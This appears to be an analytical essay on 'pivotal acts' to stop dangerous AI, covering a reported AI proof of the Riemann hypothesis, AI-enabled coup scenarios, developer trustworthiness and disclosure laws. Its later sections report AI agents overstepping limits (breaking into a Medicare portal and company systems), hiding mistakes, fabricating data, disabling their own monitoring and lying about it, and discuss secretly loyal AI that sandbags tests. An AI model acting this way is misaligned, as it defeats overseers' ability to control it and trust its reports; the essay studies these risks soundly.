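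AI systems have since solved major problems in mathematics too. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and announced the next day that it was valid. Earlier that year OpenAI's systems had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October the company released more than 700 other results at once.

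The Riemann hypothesis was a prominent example in older arguments about AI. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a thought experiment, possibly from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without causing any such harm. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad independence in the world. Ngo had hoped for something close to this order of events.

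In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the result should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky compared the result to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well short of weapons grade but made by a process that might soon go further. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

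The proof supports Ngo's prediction that AI could master mathematics before it became an overwhelming danger. It counts less against Yudkowsky than it first appears, because he said in 2021 that this was possible. It is also little evidence about whether the thinking involved was shallow. Ngo pictured a system that was trained on intellectual problems and never learned to act in the world. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge got the proof by patiently prompting one of Anthropic's unreleased models, but Snider notes that the laboratories are also training their models for broad independence. The proof therefore doesn't show that developers can give a model mathematical ability without the ability to act in the world.

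It did not stop any rival project either, which fits Arbital's old judgement that proving the hypothesis would not be pivotal.

### From theorems to alignment

The proof also illustrates why success in mathematics may not carry over to alignment. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). People can still know the theorem is true without reading the proof, because the checker verifies it. But nobody has a program that can check the claim "this AI will not harm people once it is much more capable". If an AI produced a 250,000-page argument for that claim, people would have to understand it or trust the AI.

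The proof doesn't test Ngo's plan for alignment research, because people would have to judge much of that work themselves. Experiments could help them, but a fix that works on a small model might fail on a system that can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversations, thought two main disagreements remained. One was whether general reasoning quickly turns a harmless AI into a dangerous one. The other was how easily politics, perhaps with the help of AI that isn't frightening, could end the danger. The evidence from mathematics is relevant only to the first.

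### Chips can be rebuilt

Even an AI strong enough to destroy every rival's equipment may be too weak, because the effect has to last. One critic of Yudkowsky proposed a pivotal act that needs no AI, launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that the surviving chips could run an AGI. The critic answered that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. That is a fair point only if people would use the decade well after a nuclear attack on several major powers.

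Destroying all GPUs has the same weakness. Yudkowsky's version counts as pivotal only if the nanomachines stay in place and prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until someone chose to lift the restriction. But ordinary processors can do much of the same work, if less efficiently. Engineers would also study how the nanomachines recognise a forbidden chip and design one that escapes detection. The AI or its operators would have to keep updating the nanomachines to counter new designs from some of the best engineers in the world.

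The team would also have to survive the response. If it acted without the backing of a major government, the nearest authorities could arrest its members, seize the AI and use it for their own purposes. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or at least credibly threaten to. But he admitted that he saw no realistic way for a project to reach that position in anything like the current world, even if it had solved alignment. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would align the AI.

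A small state might not give the team much protection. The state would have helped destroy a great deal of other people's property without their consent, and larger governments would be strongly tempted to take the AI. One reply was that nobody would want to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth. This may be true, but the team's safety would then depend on its ability to threaten every other government.

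### Does a limited act need complete alignment?

A pivotal act was appealing because developers would have to align an AI for only one limited task and could solve the rest of the problem later. Critics argue that this is impossible because the act's effects have to last. They say an AI that can only destroy chips isn't enough, because governments will seize it and rebuild. The AI would have to hold off every government for as long as necessary, coping with armies, sabotage and clever evasion in situations that nobody foresaw. Critics say that someone who could align an AI for all of that could probably align one for almost anything.

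Defenders have offered several ways out:

- **Propaganda.** An AI could persuade governments and the public to accept the restrictions, so that nobody fights back. But Yudkowsky himself thinks superhuman manipulation is just about the worst subject in which to try to align an AI.
- **Machines that need no defending.** Nanomachines could destroy GPUs, resist removal and do little else, even if the police arrested everyone who built them. Engineers would then look for designs that the machines do not recognise, and nobody would be free to update the machines.
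- **Smaller interventions.** A comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests using fast emulations of human brains to watch AGI projects and intervene locally, without destroying property on a large scale. The team would still need access to those projects, or some way to overcome the people guarding them.

The critics' argument is strong, but it treats two kinds of alignment as one. An AI that decides for itself how to govern the world must understand and care about what people value. An AI that defends a team may only need to follow orders reliably while human operators choose the targets and negotiate with governments. This is less than complete alignment, but it is still very hard, since a misunderstood order could be fatal and events may move too fast for the operators to review each decision. The project could use a less fully aligned AI by leaving more decisions to its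 operators, but everyone else would then have to rely on their judgement and restraint.

### Trading power for consent

One commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a project with less of one needs more of the other. At one extreme, a person who could build a planet-sized aligned AI in a basement would need nobody's permission. At the other, a ruler with unlimited political power could stop dangerous projects without any advanced AI. Neither case is realistic, so a workable plan needs some of both.

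The less a project has to do by force, the weaker its AI can be. A company acting alone would have to find the chips, disable them, prevent their replacement and protect itself from every state. If one major government backed it, the company would not have to fear arrest at home, but it would still face rivals abroad. If all the countries that make advanced chips agreed to a halt, inspectors could do most of the enforcement, and an AI might only have to look for hidden data centres in power records and satellite images. People could test such an AI on known sites, and a mistake would mean a wasted inspection. The same commenter noted that weaker and less general systems are easier to align and test, and suggested removing abilities a system does not need, such as programming.

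Ngo proposed two acts of this political kind in 2021. AI could help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce evidence of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders restrict progress. Yudkowsky thought effective monitoring was politically impossible, and that any monitoring governments would accept would not work for long once the knowledge had spread. He also asked why people were not already doing the monitoring, since the AI would do so little of the work. He regarded the second proposal as superhuman manipulation.

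In objecting to monitoring, he partly misses the plan's appeal, which is that the AI does little. People may also become able to do things they can't do now. As Ngo pointed out, nobody could have drawn up a good plan for nuclear arms control before knowing how uranium enrichment worked. Persuasion also doesn't have to be manipulative. If a developer lets outside experts watch its model deceive its testers, the experts may be alarmed because the evidence is good. This requires a developer willing to reveal alarming facts about its own product, and an audience with reason to think the demonstration is genuine.

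In the later conversation, the researcher Carl Shulman responded to Yudkowsky's point that the treaties on biological weapons had failed. Shulman said those treaties had no provisions for verification because the great powers did not care much about such weapons. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and it worked. He thought the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be an unenforced statement of safety principles that every country would sign while continuing to build dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky found this highly plausible. Shulman's examples suggest that verification can work when governments want it to, so persuading them to want it may be the harder task.

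Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Not every country can mine uranium, and enrichment long required advanced technology. He also expected AI, unlike nuclear bombs, to produce more and more wealth until it reaches some unknown level of capability and destroys the world. A government that restricts AI therefore gives up a great deal of money and can't be sure where the danger begins.

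Better algorithms also mean political control has to tighten over time. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that seven years of improvements had cut the computing power needed for a fixed task by a factor of 44. At that rate, a system that needs 44,000 chips today would need 1,000 after seven years and about 23 after fourteen. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep control for the first seven years if they held all the training chips and it was clear what level of AI was dangerous. He thought they might have to control individual GPUs after a major change in methods. A project with broad consent could begin with a much weaker AI than one acting alone, but its inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites for as long as the halt lasted.

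## Would the leading developers use such power honestly and with restraint?

A project that performed a pivotal act for everyone's benefit would have to behave well at three stages. Beforehand, it would have to tell the truth about what its AI could do and what had gone wrong in testing, so that outsiders could judge whether the act was necessary or likely to work. During the act, it would have to disable the dangerous projects and leave banks, armies and parliaments alone. Afterwards, it would have to give up a power that nobody else was strong enough to take away. Good or bad conduct at one stage wouldn't guarantee the same at the next. For example, a company could report every incident for years and then keep the power.

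### Standards for a trustworthy project

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), drafted in 2017, sets a standard for such projects. The people in command must be trustworthy and committed to the common good. The project must be able to keep its research private and protect it from theft. It also needs enough money and computing power, and staff who habitually look for ways their own safety arguments could fail. In a comment on the post, Bensinger quoted a 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy, in which a project also needs a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. At the time, MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the conditions, though it saw ways for projects to do so.

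The summary also describes a "stable period" that should follow once a project has ended the immediate danger with a successful act. People could then improve their judgement and knowledge before deciding anything permanent. MIRI expected irreversible decisions about humanity's long-term future to turn out catastrophically badly if people made them in a hurry. It also wanted the project's AI to have only the abilities it needed for the act. That would limit what its owners could do with it, but any further restraint would have to come from people. The limit would be small if Yudkowsky is right to doubt that an AI can be very strong at only one task.

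These standards conflict with the demand for honesty beforehand, because the secrecy that protects a project's research from theft also makes the project harder to check. The project can avoid part of this conflict by keeping its methods secret and disclosing its capabilities. It could announce that its model can break into most banks, and let outside experts confirm this, without explaining how to train such a model. Rivals would still learn from the announcement that this is possible, so even a well-meaning project would be tempted to say nothing.

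### Would the winners hand control back?

In 2022 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, responded to the objection that a small subset of humanity should not get so much control over the future. He agreed that such a group must not decide directly how the future goes. He wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but since none exists, stopping the danger falls to whoever is there when it arrives. He called this an "enormous moral hazard", because the people who save the world could then shape it to their own taste. He wanted them to stop the immediate danger and leave the larger questions to some process that lets moral views keep developing. To illustrate the stakes, he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago.

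Soares felt fairly confident that a project which had solved alignment would find a good process. One of his reasons was that people could take their time once nobody could destroy the world tomorrow, and that human science has a good record with problems that look hard. This is a reason to think people could find a good way to hand over power. It doesn't show that those holding the power would look for one or feel they had time, since pressure can build up inside a project even after it has beaten all its rivals.

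He also pointed out that alignment researchers had spent a long time working out how to pass the decision on and had found many careful, indirect approaches. But researchers rarely control the organisations they work for. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, did not decide where to drop it. In one forum debate about AGI, a participant trusted the leading researchers not to build anything that would make their chief executive ruler of the world. Another replied that politicians and company leaders would make the contentious decisions about training, under pressure from elections and markets.

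Soares argues that aligning an AGI takes great competence and an unusual degree of sanity, and he expects people who have both to be more willing than most to guard against the moral hazard of holding such power. This may be true if a small group of exceptionally clear thinkers solves alignment, but it is less likely if a rich company solves it by running thousands of AI systems as researchers, because its leaders would only have needed to be good at raising money. Solving alignment also would not prevent misuse, since an aligned AI would help its developers take over a country as reliably as it would help them protect one.

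Soares added that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, which gives a sensible winner a reason to let their morals develop. But a ruler can do that without giving anyone else a say.

His last reason was that he knew the researchers personally. As far as he could tell, every serious alignment researcher was trying to avoid imposing their own views on the future and took egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. This is evidence about those people, but they belonged to a small field and none of them held the power in question. The people who run a leading developer today also have investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

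Even a winner with no selfish motive could find it hard to give up control. One reader who strongly endorsed Soares's essay was troubled that a future free to choose its own course could also permit torture. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering would therefore have a moral reason to keep control, and could do so with a clear conscience.

### How a few people could take power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They start from the fact that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace all of them, and developers could make those systems loyal to a single leader.

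Open loyalty of this kind would attract opposition, especially in an army, but secret loyalty might not. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with AI systems that obey only the chief executive. These systems train the next generation to appear to serve everybody while working for the chief executive, and that generation passes the loyalty on to the successors it designs. Years later the army buys robots that one of these systems helped to design. The army tests them carefully, but the AI has had a long time to prepare for the tests, and the chief executive can order the robots to act at any time.

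When Forethought published the report in April 2025, this was still very hard. It would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed, and the deception that developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover. Automated research removes the first obstacle, because no human colleague has to know about the work. Detection methods will also improve, but an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is examining, and may not get to see the training data or the inside of the model.

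A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could also take power without placing AI in any army or ministry. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI at the level of a human expert, each able to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. With that much labour, a few people could design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign against the constitution. They might not need to control much of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. They could also hide how capable their AI was by telling it to do badly in tests.

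A pivotal act in the narrow sense would create this kind of exclusive access. Forethought lists sabotaging rival projects, buying more chips and lobbying for restrictions on competitors as ways a leading project could extend its lead. A project that shut down every dangerous rival would have the only advanced AI in the world, and nobody else would have a system strong enough to audit it.

Someone could take power without setting out to rule. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a scientist called Nathan Reeves runs the US government's AI project and fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. To prevent this, he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House. He ends up as head of state, though many people would sympathise with his motive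 at each step.

Forethought thinks that countermeasures could make the danger very small if work on them starts early. Some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so rules that remove the opportunity could also keep them from considering it. Every powerful person also has some reason to support such rules, because somebody else might carry out a coup.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argued against training AGI in secret. He expected the first company to reach AGI to keep quiet while the system automated the company's research. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest AIs were trustworthy, and only the company's leaders and some officials in the US executive branch would read their reports. Secrecy would prevent outside experts from catching the group's mistakes and the public from objecting if the leaders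 began to gather power. This worry applies almost as much to a well-meaning project as to an ambitious one, since both would rely on a few people to catch every problem.

### The developers' promises

No company has yet held power on this scale, so the record only shows how developers behave when much less is at stake. It also mixes three kinds of conduct. If a company's staff ordered an AI to break into a government website, that would be misuse and evidence that the company lacks restraint. If the AI broke in while looking up drug prices, that would be misconduct by the AI, which suggests that the company has poor control over it. If the company then waited a month to tell anyone, or kept its best model unreleased without saying how good it was, that would be commercial secrecy. Such secrecy is common and doesn't imply that a company would abuse power, but it matters here because everyone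 else would depend on the developer's account of its own AI.

Critch (2023), a prominent opponent of pivotal acts, thought well of OpenAI's honesty. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he wrote that the company's behaviour fitted his understanding of its public statements, and that its charter exposed it to useful pressure from its staff and the public. He thought critics were attacking OpenAI so heavily because its openness gave them material, and that these attacks would teach other companies to be less forthright. He had a much lower opinion of Microsoft and wanted regulators to stop it from training large AI models at all. But he didn't conclude that OpenAI should perform a pivotal act. He thought powerful institutions usually increase the danger when they pursue grand strategies rather than trying to work well as part of society.

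Six months later, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later found that his conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the board had full legal authority over the company and still could not make it last. A board would need more effective control than that to stop a pivotal act, or to make the company give up power after one.

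In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo was among those who refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report, and Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares. Former employees are among the few people who can contradict what a developer says about itself, so pressing them to stay silent counts against Critch's favourable judgment more than keeping an ordinary trade secret would.

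Google and Meta have also had lapses. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The next month it released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 model with a leaderboard score from an unreleased version tuned for conversation. This made the public model look better than it was, as one would expect from a company selling a product. Before a pivotal act, a project might instead want its AI to look weak until it was ready to act, so honest advertising is weak evidence of how a company would behave then.

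Anthropic's case is closer to the question because it concerns a promise of restraint. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision featured in a campaign described in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). The campaign's text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape control. Its signatories call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, the day before the company's shares went on sale.

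Soares signed it. In 2022 he had praised alignment researchers, not the companies that employ them, so signing is consistent with what he wrote then, but it suggests that his earlier confidence does not extend to Anthropic. The signatories do not all share his reasons, since some have founded AI companies of their own and a few favour faster development. The signatures show that distrust of Anthropic is broad, but they are not separate evidence of what the company has done.

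The change of policy itself is better evidence. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead without making the world safer, and Anthropic may have had good reason to stop promising a pause. But a promise to hand back power after a pivotal act would also be one the company made alone about its own future conduct, and it could find good reasons to withdraw that promise when the time came. By then, unlike in February 2026, it might have no competitors and no government able to object.

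By contrast, Anthropic has refused a powerful customer and faced serious consequences. It sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), though in August a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

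The dispute shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a loss to keep its AI out of uses it considers wrong, but also that a company's restraint may not be enough, because a government can punish the company or buy from someone else. Refusing to let others misuse an AI is also easier than refusing to use it oneself. The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Forethought has a similar worry about secret loyalties. The control a company needs to block an illegal order would also let it give orders of its own if it were ambitious.

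### When the AI breaks the rules

In the best-documented incident, OpenAI gave an internal agent the routine task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it instead broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

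Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

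Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, accepted that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The breach was therefore misconduct by the AI and isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted power. The company may not have known about it for as long as 54 days, and an honest developer can't disclose what it hasn't discovered. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI volunteered the truth, including the flaw its agent had exploited, but slowly and through an address meant for the public. If a leading project were only a few weeks ahead, a similar delay could use up all the time others had to respond.

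In September OpenAI promised to report AI misbehaviour more systematically, under a new framework that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The first six cases, all from training or evaluation, included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By the middle of October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

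Four days later the company described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If an agent can switch off its monitor and lie about it, the company's records may be wrong, and so may its good-faith statements to the public.

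Other developers have similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems in four cybersecurity tests, which the company had wrongly connected to the internet. Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered a company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same to three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). There is no evidence that any of the developers wanted these break-ins. These cases show that four of the leading developers cannot yet reliably confine an AI to its task, which a limited pivotal act would require.

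OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing cases that embarrass it. It also admitted in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many it leaves out. Critch's 2023 warning also still applies. If the developer that reports most gets most of the blame, the others will learn to report less.

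### Strong models behind closed doors

Part of Kokotajlo's forecast has come true. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the companies can fix this, while others want them to stop training new models.

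Both companies have published mathematical results that these models helped to produce, so the models are not completely hidden. But a proof reveals little about how good a model is at hacking or persuasion, and outsiders have had to rely on anonymous employees to learn about the trouble with controlling the models.

Holding back a dangerous model is a form of restraint that loses the company sales and protects the public from some kinds of harm. But it also gives a few people sole use of the most capable AI, one of Forethought's main conditions for a coup. Employees told Mills that the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If they do, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company is being careful or gathering power, because either way they would see only that it had stopped releasing its best models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills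 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Some of the employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. These are anonymous opinions, and they concern recklessness more than a wish to rule. Still, the employees know more about the unreleased models than any regulator does.

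A developer's researchers are also a check on it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the public attention that followed. A company that depends on thousands of researchers can't easily keep a plan to seize power secret from all of them. Secrecy would be easier once AI had replaced most of them.

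### What the disclosure laws would miss

When Forethought's report appeared, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. That changed somewhat when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

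These deadlines would improve on OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have run out by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. But California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copies health spending data probably meets neither condition. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so the law does nothing about the weeks before the company notices.

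The laws would reveal even less about a planned seizure of power. They rely mainly on what the developer reports, and they don't require it to say who can use its strongest model without supervision or what its leaders intend to do with it. If a secretly loyal AI underperformed in tests on its master's orders, honest employees would unknowingly send the state a false assessment. Whistleblower protection helps only if some human knows about the plan. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

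California's law could also fail to cover a national project like the one Reeves runs in Forethought's scenario, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. Neither state can inspect a project in China.

Illinois will go further in 2028, when it becomes the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can look for things a company has not reported. To find a secret loyalty, Forethought recommends examining the model, its training data and its training code, and securing them well enough that even senior executives can't tamper with them. It also recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Auditors would then have an AI about as capable as the one they were examining,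 and the developer would no longer have the exclusive access that a unilateral pivotal act depends on.

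## How does trust in developers change the estimated date of a pivotal act?

Until independent audits exist, people outside the companies have to guess when a developer might be able to carry out a pivotal act, and the guess depends partly on how far they trust it. More trust might seem to mean a later date, since a restrained company would not hurry to use force. But three dates matter here, and trust does not move them all in the same direction:

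- The capability date is when some project first has AI able to carry out a pivotal act by any means, including force.
- The use date is when a project would carry out the act, given the means it allows itself and the consent it seeks.
- The deadline is when a project that would cause a catastrophe first has AI able to cause it.

A pivotal act helps only if the use date comes before the deadline. Trust can change what developers do, or only what outsiders believe about them. The worked examples below give dates in months from today, using invented numbers that are not forecasts.

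### The means a project allows itself

Suppose a project will have an AI in month 12 that could shut down all its rivals by force. The project could instead help governments enforce an agreed halt, using an AI that searches for hidden data centres. That AI will be ready in month 18, and negotiations will take another nine months, so the halt will begin in month 27. A project willing to use either method would act in month 12, so ruling out force delays the act by 15 months.

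The use date is the earliest date of any act a project permits itself, so ruling out an act can only delay that date or leave it unchanged.

The AI for agreed enforcement arrives later, even though enforcement with consent should need less power than coercion. The example assumes that governments would insist on a system with a long record of reliability, which takes time to build. If they accepted a weaker system sooner, the two dates would be closer together.

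The length of the negotiations depends on whether the project is honest and whether governments believe it. If the project truthfully told governments in month 9 what its AI would soon be able to do, and they believed it, the talks could take nine months and finish in month 18, just as the AI became ready. A project with a reputation for exaggeration might need much longer, or never get an agreement.

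Rob Bensinger of MIRI has argued against adding steps of this kind. He expects that once some group works out how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process is completed first. He also expects safety-conscious projects to be much slower than the others. Any step that isn't crucial for alignment therefore makes it more likely that the careful project finishes too late or cuts corners on safety for lack of time.

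Bensinger distinguishes between making one AI project safer and reducing the overall risk of disaster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator blocked tests for the virus. This reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a rule could make one AI project less likely to cause a disaster while making a disaster from another project more likely. He favours slowing the whole field down today, but objects to delays that bind only the careful project when it already has an AGI and is trying to align it.

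His argument is sound but incomplete, because negotiation does more than delay the same act. It replaces an act of force in month 12 with a different act, and it gives the project 15 more months to test its AI. Whether the project has those months depends on the deadline.

### What a lack of misuse tells outsiders

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab already has AI able to carry out a pivotal act. Such an AI would presumably also be very useful for stealing money or blackmailing officials, but the outsider has seen no sign of misuse. How much this should lower the 30% estimate depends on what the lab would have done with the AI if it had it.

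Suppose first that a lab with the capability would have avoided visible misuse with a probability of only 0.2. A lab without the capability has nothing to misuse, so it stays quiet for certain. Bayes' rule then gives:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.08

The chance that the lab has the capability falls from 30% to about 8%. If the outsider trusts the lab and puts the probability of restraint at 0.95, the same calculation gives about 29%, so seeing no misuse barely changes the outsider's estimate. People who trust a lab's restraint should therefore find a hidden capability more credible, because they would not expect to see any trace of it.

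The lack of misuse is also weak evidence that the lab is restrained. An outsider who starts by giving each of these two descriptions of the lab a 50% chance ends up giving the restrained one a 56% chance. The rise is small because most labs that show no misuse have nothing to misuse.

The figure of 0.2 applies to an impatient lab. A patient lab that wanted power would avoid small crimes and hide its AI until it was ready, so its probability of staying quiet might also be 0.95. Distrusting a lab makes its silence reassuring only if the outsider expects the lab to misuse its AI quickly and visibly.

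Honesty has the opposite effect to restraint. Suppose an honest lab would announce the capability with a probability of 0.9, and a secretive lab with a probability of 0.1, whether or not it also misused the AI. The outsider has seen neither an announcement nor any misuse. Starting again from 30%, the chance that the lab has the capability is now:

| | Honest lab | Secretive lab |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 4% | 27% |
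| Unrestrained and impatient | 1% | 7% |

A hidden capability is most credible at a lab that keeps its best models internal because it fears they are unsafe, and says little about them. Anthropic and OpenAI could come close to this if the internal debates that Mills reported lead them to stop public releases.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

Outsiders usually judge a company by the models they can use. If its internal models are better, outsiders will estimate too late a capability date.

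METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has published some evidence on the size of this gap. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart that scores Anthropic's public and internal models on the same capability index. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated from the chart that the best internal model led the best public one by about 5 points on average between late February and late September 2026. The trend on the index is 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress.

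In the example, an AI that could shut down rivals in month 12 would then become visible to outsiders in month 14. If a careless rival were only three months behind, outsiders would have one month to respond instead of three.

Nine weeks may be too low. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, and a small team could have had it earlier. The data also stop in September, whereas Mills's sources described the November models as far more powerful than the public ones. On the other hand, dprkay noticed that two internal models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public ones of the same date, or about three weeks of progress. These were probably different versions of the same underlying model. A general index can't show whether an internal model is unusually good at the skills a pivotal act would need, such as breaking into other companies' computers.

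The gap matters more as progress speeds up. AP (2026) reported, based on METR's assessment, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the index rose by 58 points a year instead of 29, a model the company held back for nine weeks would be 10 points ahead of publicly available models instead of 5.

A company can also work faster when only it can use a strong model. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux called the Astra model probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and said it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. These were product plans, and staff have reason to praise their own model, so the six months doesn't measure OpenAI's lead. Still, his account suggests that a company can gain ground on its rivals while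 outsiders still see only its previous model.

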